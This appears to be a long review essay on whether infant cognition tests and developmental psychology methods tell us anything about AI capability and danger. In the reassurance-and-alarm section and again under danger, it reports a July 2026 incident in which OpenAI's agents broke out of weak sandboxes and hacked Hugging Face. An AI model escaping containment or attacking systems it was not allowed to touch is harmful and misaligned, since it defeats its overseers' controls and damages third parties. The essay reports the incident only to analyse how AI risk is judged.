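Meta's V-JEPA models are based on LeCun's technical proposal. They predict internal representations instead of pixels, so they can ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf beside a road. They are the closest thing to a direct test of his idea, and their results are mixed, with high scores on the original IntPhys but not on IntPhys 2.

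His latest academic paper, *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, is more about how babies learn than what they know. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out that a child decides what to pay attention to and switches between watching, trying things out and listening to other people. An AI model learns "essentially *nothing*" from experience once its developers release it, and engineers have to prepare new data and retrain it when conditions change. Dupoux and colleagues regard recent methods that let models adapt during use as minor variations on a rigid system. They propose a design with three parts: System A learns by observing, System B learns by acting, and System M decides when to use each and what to learn from.

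They also propose two kinds of test. Unit tests would check one part at a time, for example how well System A generalises from a small amount of data. Integration tests would compare whole systems with people, by counting the attempts needed to learn a new video game or the hours of speech needed to learn a language. IntPhys 2 tests what a model expects after training, not how efficiently the model learned to expect it. On LeCun's current view, the most important thing about infants is how efficiently they learn, and a machine could pass the infant physics tests without learning that efficiently.

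### Gopnik on imitation and truth

Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, argues that children find out what is true by acting on the world, while language models pass on what people have said. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), which she wrote with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, does not treat imitation as a lesser skill, since it lets people use discoveries without making them again. A language model that writes grammatical sentences is evidence that a learner can acquire grammar by imitation alone, and researchers can use such models to find out which other abilities can be learned this way and which cannot.

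Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested for innovation with tasks that require a new use for a familiar thing. In one, the participant has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People usually associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot would work. Children and adults usually chose the teapot, and most of the language models of the time did so less often. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is more useful for understanding what Gopnik means by innovation than for judging current systems.

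Gopnik calls such models a cultural technology, an idea she discussed in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Her most recent essay, *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026), uses three stories, about a golem, stone soup and a digital child. In the stone soup folk tale, strangers promise a village a soup made from a stone, and the villagers end up supplying all the real ingredients. Gopnik has used the tale to argue that the intelligence in AI comes largely from the people who wrote the training text and corrected the models' answers.

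Gopnik's argument fits the four steps less neatly than the others do, because she focuses more on how children investigate than on what infants expect. It is strongest against a model that only answers from its training. An AI agent that writes a program, runs it and fixes it when it fails has found something out, at least about software. Her distinction between passing on information and finding things out still applies to such a system, but it no longer separates all machines from all children.

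### Aircraft without flapping wings

A critic can accept everything these researchers say about children and still deny that it applies to machines. Lake and colleagues cite the standard version of this objection, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which says that the Wright brothers and others succeeded in flying only after they stopped copying birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Lake and colleagues don't dispute the objection. They call AI research that ignores human cognition "perfectly reasonable" and say that their article has little bearing on it.

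In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) offers the core systems as an answer to where human knowledge begins. In a CBMM lecture, *A developmental perspective on brains, minds and machines*, she recommends that anyone who wants to build machines "with minds that could at all connect with ours" study how people come to know things. So Spelke and Lake's group have mostly argued that a *human-like* machine needs an infant's foundations, which is a narrower claim than that any capable machine needs them.

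The reply that applies to all machines is about unfamiliar situations. Dupoux and colleagues argue that real life keeps changing and always includes cases that no training set covers, so more data alone will not solve the problem. On this view, a machine that became capable without starting from infant abilities would match people wherever its training had prepared it, but could fail anywhere else. The teenager who understands that snow is slippery would cope even with a first snowfall.

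This is a good answer to the critic if the machine depends on having seen something similar before, but it is less convincing if the machine has learned general principles in some other way. An aircraft can fly through weather no aircraft has met before because its designers understood aerodynamics, which birds do not. Driving is also an awkward example for LeCun, because driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though they rely on detailed maps, laser sensors and enormous amounts of driving data, and none learned in 20 hours. To answer the critic fully, supporters would have to show that only something like an infant's knowledge carries over to new situations, which they cannot do through the comparison with children.

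### Reassurance and alarm

Supporters of this view draw opposite conclusions about danger. Some, of whom LeCun is the best known, think a machine without a baby's abilities is a long way from being a threat. In May 2024, he wrote on social media that before anyone urgently works out how to control systems much smarter than people, someone should have at least a hint of how to design a system smarter than a house cat. In 2026, he and his co-authors still thought that fully autonomous learning systems were "probably decades away".

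Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also has "zero concerns" about recent incidents involving rogue AI agents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said that the agents had done what people asked of them and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the sandboxes, but this is a different argument from the one about babies and cats. If better sandboxes would have prevented the break-in, safety depended on the sandboxes, not on limits to what the agents could do.

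LeCun's reassurance is also temporary by his own account. If his research programme succeeds, it will remove one of his reasons not to worry and add new risks. Dupoux and colleagues warn that a machine with a child's freedom to explore would be harder to keep to its intended objectives, and that it might pursue internal signals such as curiosity in harmful ways, much as animals can become addicted.

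Gopnik thinks many stories about a superintelligent AI that takes over the world repeat the legend of the golem, a clay creature that comes to life and often escapes its maker's control. The John Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that this is "not the correct story" about current systems. She adds that people who misunderstand what AI is may prepare for the wrong problems, so she does not think AI is harmless.

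The alarming conclusion is that a powerful system without common sense will cause accidents. Weihs and Kembhavi drew it in *Is AI smarter than an infant?* from the poor results on InfLevel, a benchmark Weihs helped build. They asked how anyone could trust a model to drive a car without evidence that it reliably understands that objects still exist when out of view. They warned that a model that might one day drive may not grasp that it cannot go through a brick wall. Luo and colleagues worry similarly about giving language models real tasks with little supervision. The InfLevel results date from 2022, and most of the networks were built to recognise actions, not to drive. A car with separate software for tracking hidden objects could be safe even if a network of that kind failed the test.

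Both conclusions can be true, since a system that could never seize power can still crash a car. But LeCun's house-cat argument works only if machines must acquire the simple abilities before they can acquire advanced ones, including dangerous ones. Weihs and Kembhavi need only the weaker claim that a system without the simple abilities is unreliable in new situations. If a machine can become an expert hacker without an infant's grasp of objects, the house-cat argument fails, but the case for alarm becomes stronger because a more powerful system would be making the mistakes.

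## The view that infant comparisons mislead about danger

Some researchers reject the assumption in LeCun's house-cat argument that AI must master basic skills before advanced ones. Babies can track hidden objects years before they can learn algebra, but that order of human development need not apply to machines. A machine that fails a baby's test might still be an excellent mathematician or hacker, so its low score should not reassure anyone.

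### Moravec's paradox

The idea goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation was that our ability to sense the world and survive in it evolved over about a billion years, whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. We are all so good at the old skills that they feel effortless, and we find reasoning hard because we haven't mastered it yet. An engineer starting from scratch doesn't inherit the results of that evolution, so the skills that feel easiest to us may be the hardest to build.

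Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thought that a skill's age alone could not explain the pattern. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He added that being better at the skill must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. He also doubted that evolution could have stored much knowledge directly in the genome. By his estimates, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the connections in a brain about 100 terabytes, roughly 250,000 times as much. On this account, evolution mostly refined the brain's design and its ways of learning.

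Erdil's explanation of why the paradox surprises us applies well to infants. People tend to judge how hard a task is by how much the best performers outdo everyone else. Some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, so mathematics looks hard. Almost every healthy baby comes to understand that a hidden toy still exists, so this understanding looks easy. But the lack of variation may only mean that evolution optimized the ability long ago.

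In December 2024, he used this reasoning to predict that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and AI research before it took over the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Two years later, the predictions about mathematics and software look good.

Moravec's paradox has weaker support than its fame suggests. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because those are the interesting ones, and ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are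 bound to show the reversal Moravec described. Narayanan also points out that object recognition, once a standard example of an ancient, deeply evolved skill that machines could not match, improved dramatically around 2012 with methods that mostly dated from the 1980s.

These are good objections to using the paradox as a law of progress, but they weaken the argument about danger much less. That argument only needs the human order of difficulty to be a poor guide to machines, not to be reversed in them. Narayanan's other criticism matters more here. He thinks reasoning about the real world depends on common sense, so there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to master. That would revive much of the view that infant abilities are foundational, at least for work outside closed domains such as chess.

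### How "jagged" came to describe AI

The current word for this unevenness, "jagged", comes from a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and some without. About half worked on 18 tasks in developing a new product. In this group, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

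The other half of the consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. Without AI, 84% found the right answer. With GPT-4, 71% did, and among those who had also received an introduction to writing prompts, 60% did. Yet the AI users' answers were rated more coherent. The two kinds of work seemed about equally hard to the people who did them, so the researchers called the boundary of what AI could usefully do a "jagged technological frontier". One hand-picked problem can't show how common such problems are, but it does show that using AI could make experienced professionals less accurate on familiar work.

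The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied "jagged" to the models themselves rather than to the frontier. In *Phrase*, a note on the term's history for the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces "jagged intelligence" to a post by Karpathy in July 2024. Karpathy's example was a model that could solve complex maths problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting study, replied within minutes to point out the earlier phrase, and Karpathy agreed that he might have come across it.

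In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy wrote that evolution shaped human brains for the survival of a tribe in the jungle, while developers shape language models to imitate text, earn rewards on maths puzzles and please users. He expected these different pressures to produce very different minds and thought it inappropriate to view the models "through an animal lens". His objection clearly covers giving models tests designed for babies.

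Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness more exactly. Because people's abilities are uneven too, Morris and colleagues measure a model against the average and spread of human performance on each task, and they also combine these measurements into a single index. A model would count as smooth if it beat people by the same margin at everything, or trailed them by the same margin. Jaggedness therefore describes how a machine compares with people, and Morris and colleagues call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". A system with a very jagged profile need not be badly made.

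In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test of a child because they know from many other children what usually goes with a high or low score. Nobody has established those links for machines. A two-year-old who looks for a toy in the wrong place is unlikely to be able to write a working computer program, but an AI model that makes the same mistake might be able to.

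### Why the unevenness may last

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, thinks the gaps in AI models' abilities may not fill in as the models improve, though many people in AI expect them to. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, she described models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. She hadn't tried the line task on her three-year-old, but thought her daughter could probably do it within a year.

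Toner mainly criticised a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It labelled GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as a primary school pupil and GPT-4 as a clever high school student, then continued the line to an automated AI researcher. She called its vertical axis her least favourite of all time. The chart encourages people to expect too much of AI, because it implies that a system at the high school level can do everything a preschooler can. It can also lead them to expect too little, because anyone who accepts the scale and sees a model fail a preschooler's task will place the model near the bottom.

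She gave several reasons why the unevenness might continue. Developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, which works for code and maths but not for planning a child's summer camps. Some jobs, like a software project, come with all the necessary information in text, while others depend on knowing which colleague to ask and which official document is out of date. Some work involves opponents who try to trick the system. Other work requires hands, or judgement that people gain through years of working with their hands. None of these reasons is that models lack a stage of infancy, though the last overlaps with that explanation.

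Toner cautioned that lasting unevenness in AI's abilities would not mean slow or harmless progress. She said AI could still overtake people at most things eventually and be very disruptive long before that. She thought the order in which abilities arrive deserved more attention than the level they might eventually reach. If a dangerous ability can arrive early, a childish weakness that lasts for years does not give people more time to prepare.

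### A flattering picture of people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks people making these comparisons often misjudge the human side too. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging an animal or machine against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. His first examples come from studies comparing chimpanzees with children. In some, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas, and the researchers attributed the difference in results to intelligence.

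Buckner finds the same mistake in the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. An infant's ten minutes with a new toy, which we might count as one example, provides 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, many from different angles, because human vision takes in at least 10 to 12 images a second. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so Buckner puts the fair total in the tens of thousands. Adults who learn a new handwritten character from a single example have also spent years reading and writing others.

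Lake and colleagues, whose work Buckner criticises, had already agreed that people bring a great deal to any new task, but they and Buckner disagree about what follows from this. Buckner thinks the comparison can't show that networks learn in a fundamentally worse way until someone counts the experience and inherited structure behind a person's quick learning.

His complaint fits the infant physics tests better than he could have known in 2021. The human annotators on IntPhys 2 had advantages that the language models lacked, and a baby scored the same way might do far worse than the annotators. Someone who reads a headline saying that AI does worse than a baby will probably picture a baby who gets nearly everything right.

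Buckner was writing about whether networks resemble human minds, but his argument also bears on danger, because an unfair test can make a machine look less able than it is. The argument has the same weakness as Baillargeon's list of reasons why an infant might fail, since a determined defender can always find another unfair condition. To settle a particular case, researchers have to rerun the test on equal terms.

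### What the argument about danger says

Whether a system can cause a particular harm depends only on the abilities that harm requires. Someone who wants to break into a company's network needs help finding and exploiting software flaws, and it doesn't matter whether the system that helps them can tell that a ball should bounce off a brick. We should therefore judge a system's danger by what it does best among the things that could hurt people. A low score on a test designed for infants is reassuring only if the harm depends on what that test measures.

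In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) observes that some people prefer to judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that their choice tends to match their overall view of AI. It makes sense to look at the best performance when assessing deliberate misuse, but the worst is at least as important for accidents, such as the car that fails to predict that a wall will stop it. Morris and colleagues come close to the same conclusion when they recommend comparing models with expert programmers for cybersecurity. They also warn that categories borrowed from human psychology may lead evaluators to overlook skills that people don't have.

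AI systems can be very capable in particular areas. By the time Toner gave her talk, they were already winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. An example closer to real harm came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The break-in would have been just as serious however those agents would have scored on an infant physics test.

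Not all the weaknesses people contrast with such achievements hold up as well. Karpathy's example about 9.11 and Toner's about crossed lines both involved models from 2024 and are out of date. In a worked example by Morris and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, visual puzzles on which people average about 64%, and its successor Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%. TinyFish's *The Gold Medal and the Clock* (2026) contrasts an Olympiad gold medal with reading an analogue clock correctly about half the time, and credits both results to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The clock figure dates from the spring, several model releases ago, and may not describe current systems. The near-chance scores of language models on IntPhys 2 are older still. The most recent weak result is GPT-6 Sol's in *PhysVista*, but that task is harder than any given to babies.

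Comparing one system's achievement with another system's low score doesn't show that any single system is uneven, only that the field is. Toner's older example is better evidence because the same models faced both the science questions and the crossed lines. It shows that advanced knowledge can coexist with failure at something very simple. The argument about danger doesn't depend on that failure persisting, because a later model that also passed the simple test would not thereby be shown to be safer.

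### Tied to its training?

The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the ARC puzzles, objects to the word "jagged" because it thinks the word obscures why AI capability is uneven. Its report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) covers a newer set of puzzle games, on which the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. The report argues that AI can automate work in any domain where the underlying model knows enough and something can tell it exactly whether an answer is right, but that its reasoning is much weaker elsewhere. The foundation therefore sees the peaks in capability as places where developers paid for training, not as the high points of a general intelligence with some odd gaps.

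When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on its own puzzles, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The model had evidently learned a good deal about ARC from its training data. This makes the rise from 41% to 75% harder to interpret, since some of it may have come from practice on similar puzzles.

Someone who thinks infant comparisons mislead about danger can accept nearly all of that and still deny that it makes anyone safer. Breaking into a computer meets both conditions, because models know a great deal about software and an attack either succeeds or fails. If hacking lies within a training domain, such domains are wide enough to include serious harm. The foundation's account even suggests watching where developers are building automatic checks for a model's answers, as a better warning sign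 than an infant test.

The report says that people's reasoning, unlike that of these models, is not bound by what they know about a domain. Buckner would probably suspect anthropofabulation here, meaning that the models are being compared with an inflated picture of human thinking. He cites research in which mathematics students relied on perception and familiar patterns much more than their finished proofs would suggest.

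### The chasm between checkable and open-ended work

A related objection is that AI's peaks in ability, though real, may matter less outside tests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Much of what people fear from AI, such as a system that improves itself without human help, would involve long, messy work with no clear score. If AI is poor at such work, its best test results exaggerate the danger.

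Their evidence comes from an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the research question from a different unpublished paper, along with six days, a $3,000 model budget and separate computing credits. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' write-ups. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders firmly rejected both write-ups, giving them overall marks of two and one out of six. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and they finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying something new. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

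These are failures of exploration, so Gopnik could reasonably see them as support for her claim that children investigate the world in a way that AI does not. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that tests of this kind used older models than most of the work it covers. Both models in the experiment now have successors. The experiment also measured open-ended research at only one point in time, so it can show a large gap but not that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with newer models.

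Even if the chasm lasts, AI could still contribute to a good deal of harm, because a person can supply the judgement that the machine lacks. A criminal could choose the target and recognise when the AI has reached a dead end. Toner tentatively suggests that combinations of people and AI may remain important for quite a long time. This argument is weaker for fears about AI acting alone over months, because nobody would be there to notice that it was stuck. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the chasm as a reason to relax. They expect very capable models to be widely available, and want society to become better at withstanding the harm that people do with them.

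## The view that the methods carry over but the milestones do not

Some researchers think AI evaluators should borrow the methods of developmental psychology but not the ages at which children pass each test. They agree that calling an AI model "three years old" is meaningless. But babies can't explain what they know, and young children often misunderstand what an experimenter wants, so developmental psychologists have had to find ways of testing minds without taking answers at face value.

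The psychologist Michael Frank made this case in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models* (2023). He compared studying children to first contact with aliens, when scientists would have to work out whether the aliens understood other minds or cause and effect. In a social media thread the same year, Frank imagined someone asking a stranger one question about graph colouring, a problem from computer science, and then drawing conclusions about what people in general can compute. He thought that many claims about language models had no better support than that, and that some relied on a single screenshot.

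Published benchmarks often lack basic checks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is named after.

### Competence and performance

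The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form of the verb and has merely slipped. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines have neglected this distinction, especially when the machine fails. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they look longer at floating objects, which suggests that they may just have poor control of their hands.

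In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast a student who passes an exam by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of nerves. They think AI researchers watch for the first case but overlook the second, partly because researchers are anxious not to treat machines as human. They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", which means dismissing a machine's success because it used a different method from ours. If a network has learned a general way to add that works on new numbers, it can add, even if no person does it that way.

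### How to test a mind that cannot explain itself

Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 talk, retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small, involuntary changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping.

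Mitchell's group found something similar in AI models with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. They asked solvers to state the rule as well as give the answer, which revealed differences that accuracy alone would not have shown. When three reasoning models, all since superseded, solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, which people looking at the coloured grids never saw.

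A matched control changes only the thing under study. Suppose a model reads that a woman leaves her keys in a drawer and that someone moves them to a shelf while she is out. If the model predicts that she will look in the drawer, it may understand that she has a false belief, or it may be naming the first place in the story. Frank suggests a comparison that psychologists already use with people, in which a photograph replaces the belief. Someone photographs the keys in the drawer before they are moved, and the model must say where the keys are in the picture. A model that passes this version but fails the first has trouble reasoning about minds in particular. If it fails both, it may be losing track of the keys.

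New stimuli help separate an ability from familiarity with a test. A 2023 study found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. The original researchers replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which those models did badly without a tool, so a model could understand analogies and still fail because it counted poorly.

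Counting here would be an incidental demand, something a task requires that is separate from the ability under test. Hu and Frank showed in 2024 how to remove one. They asked language models which was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each sentence. The probabilities often revealed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that false-belief tests can also understate a base model's ability when it cannot answer in the required format. Lack of practice can hide ability too. Andrew Lampinen re-examined a grammar study in which people had beaten language models after receiving instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

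This kind of error matters when assessing danger, because a model that fails a hacking test for an incidental reason may succeed once a user words the request differently. But there has to be a limit to such excuses. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught American Sign Language, since a chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because the researchers had removed the most likely excuse, this failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

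Evaluators also need several tasks for each ability, because any one task may measure something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the usual standard: tests of one ability should agree with one another, and agree less with tests of other abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. One popular test of social bias describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might get this wrong, but so might one that reasons badly. Models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. Format mattered too, as benchmarks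 that used a language model to grade free-text answers tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were supposed to measure.

These methods do not guarantee a quick or correct answer. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies reached for a puppet that had helped a climber up a hill more often than for one that had pushed the climber down. In 2012 another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only in the helping scene. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies showed no preference. The first team's lead author replied in 2015 that the new version had made the climber's goal unclear, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell admires this persistence, but an AI model would be replaced several times in 17 years. Evaluators can at least rerun a test on a model in an afternoon.

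### Why an age score fails

A child's age-equivalent score is the age at which the typical child gets the same test result. Test publishers advise caution with these scores even for children. In an example from Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents*, a rise from 50 to 55 points on a vocabulary test moves a child's age equivalent from four years to four years and four months. A rise from 165 to 170 adds 22 months, because older children improve more slowly. Pearson warns against averaging age equivalents or using them to diagnose a child.

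Still, children develop in roughly the same order and at roughly the same pace, so a girl with the vocabulary of a typical four-year-old probably has most of a four-year-old's other abilities too. Machines have no known shared course of this kind, so two very different profiles can end up with the same label. Here is an invented example, with scores out of ten:

| Task | Child | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
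| Finding hidden objects | 8 | 1 |
| Working out what someone wants | 6 | 3 |
| Counting | 5 | 10 |
| Vocabulary | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 6 |

If an AI model and a typical four-year-old both average 6 on a test, both are "four years old", but only the child is likely to find a toy under a blanket. People may also use the label to guess at abilities the test doesn't measure, such as asking for help when stuck.

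Real age scores have produced results just as odd. *CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) has 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities from Piaget's theory. The researchers gave a selection of them to people aged six to 20, found that scores rose with age (a correlation of about 0.7), and fitted a formula to turn a score into an age. The formula gave GPT-4 an age of 20, although the model scored 59.4 on planning and the human adults scored 95.6. It gave a much weaker model, OPT 6.7B, an age of six and a half. But OPT did no better than guessing on whether objects stay the same and go on existing, with 24 of 50 two-choice questions right. One such question is whether a ball is still on the table when a cloth covers it. The published scores imply that the formula would give an age of more than three and a half to a system that guessed every answer.

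An age score requires a particular level on one task to go with a particular level on another. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on knowledge tests matched their rankings on reasoning tests about as closely as rankings on different knowledge tests matched one another. A defender of age scores could cite this as evidence that abilities in machines go together, but it only shows that a model which beats its rivals at one thing tends to beat them at others. The rankings would still agree if every model were strong on vocabulary and weak on hidden objects.

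Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, tried to create that link artificially by getting AI agents to perform like children of a chosen age on ten tasks inspired by a standard children's intelligence test. Telling an agent to act a certain age did not work reliably. Detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning helped the stronger models, but mostly with language. Working memory and visual reasoning remained hard to match to an age. This evidence is indirect, because imitating a child is a different task from having a child's abilities, but it suggests that language and memory can be at different levels more easily in a machine than in a child.

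### Measurement invariance

Even a carefully controlled test may assume that the human ability it measures exists in the machine as a single ability. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a language model a psychological test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead.

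Their objection concerns measurement invariance, the requirement that a test works the same way in each group that takes it. A simple model of the score on question *i* is:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the hidden trait, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects it, αᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is noise. A test is invariant if test-takers with the same ξ have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. If λᵢ is large for children and close to zero for language models, a child and a model can get the same score for unrelated reasons.

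Personality questionnaires show how a test designed for people can mislead when given to a machine. They include statements worded in opposite directions, so someone who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an early study in which language models tended to agree with both, and their answers did not form the five traits that the questionnaire measures in people. Agreeing with both statements cancels out in the score, so a model like this can appear to have an average personality. Tests of object permanence could fail in a similar way. A machine might use one mechanism to predict video and a largely separate one to answer written questions about hidden toys.

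Millière and Rathkopf reply that researchers can use human abilities to choose what to look for without deciding in advance what they will find. They can start with object permanence, which they know how to recognize in people, then give the machine several tasks that test it and see whether success on one goes with success on the others. If it doesn't, they have learned that object permanence is not a single ability in that machine. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that when a model's answers lack the human pattern, the test method may be at fault, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

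Many useful comparisons don't need invariance between people and machines, because they compare a system with itself. Moore, Oakes and colleagues took this approach in tests for DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, described in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*. Their object permanence videos vary how the object moves, whether it wrongly appears or disappears, and whether its size or shape is new to the system. Scenes in which almost nothing happens show how often the system calls a video plausible by default. If the system does well with familiar objects but badly with new shapes, the evaluators have found a weakness in how it generalises, regardless of how infants perform on the same test.

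Sühr and colleagues also want evaluators to use psychology's methods, but on traits defined for machines. Some of these traits may have no human counterpart, and a search that starts from human abilities could miss them. This view also supports narrower claims than the headlines make. Without evidence of invariance, meaning that a test measures the same thing in models and infants, an evaluator can report that a model loses track of objects behind a screen, but not that it has the object permanence of a four-month-old.

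## Does a pass or a failure show what a machine understands?

A model's score on an infant test may not reflect what the model understands, though most conclusions about infant tests for AI assume that it does. A model can pass for a reason unrelated to the ability under test (a false pass) or fail despite having at least part of that ability (a false failure). Since mid-2025 researchers have found evidence of both, often in the same models that produced the headline results.

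### Surprise in the wrong place

The usual surprise score averages a model's prediction error over the whole picture for the whole video. A violation may cover only a small part of the picture for a moment, so most of the averaged error is unrelated to it. Xu and Cai therefore found the first frame at which the possible and impossible videos differ, marked the patches of the picture where the object differs from then on, and calculated the score from those patches alone.

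In one pair from the Physical Concepts videos, the local score was +0.0691 and the whole-video score was −0.0169. The model was more surprised by the impossible video at the place where the impossible thing happened, but the usual method counts the pair as a failure. A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. The model divides the picture into 196 patches. Suppose the violation covers ten of them (an illustrative number) and the other 186 have an average score of x:

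(10 × 0.0691 + 186 × x) / 196 = −0.0169

This gives x = −0.0215. A background effect less than a third as large as the effect at the violation is enough to reverse the result, because there is so much more background.

The opposite also happens. The pair that passed with a whole-video score of only 0.0007 had a local score of −0.0318, so at the violation itself the model predicted the impossible video better than the possible one. Xu and Cai compared the two measures on 150 pairs:

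| | Whole-video score right | Whole-video score wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local score right | 47 | 24 |
| Local score wrong | 19 | 60 |

The measures disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). The model passed 66 pairs in the usual way, but 19 of those were false passes by the local measure.

These counts come from a small V-JEPA about an eighth of the way through training on head-camera video from young children. It was right on 44% of pairs by the whole-video score and 47% by the local one, which is no better than guessing. A model that had learned the physics might show much less disagreement. Agreement between the measures doesn't show understanding either. They agreed on about 89% of pairs both before the model had learned anything and at the end of training, when its accuracy was still near 50%.

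The local score changes some conclusions about which model is better. On continuity, the V-JEPA trained on recordings of three children loses its lead over the much larger one trained on internet video, scoring about 54% to the larger model's 73%.

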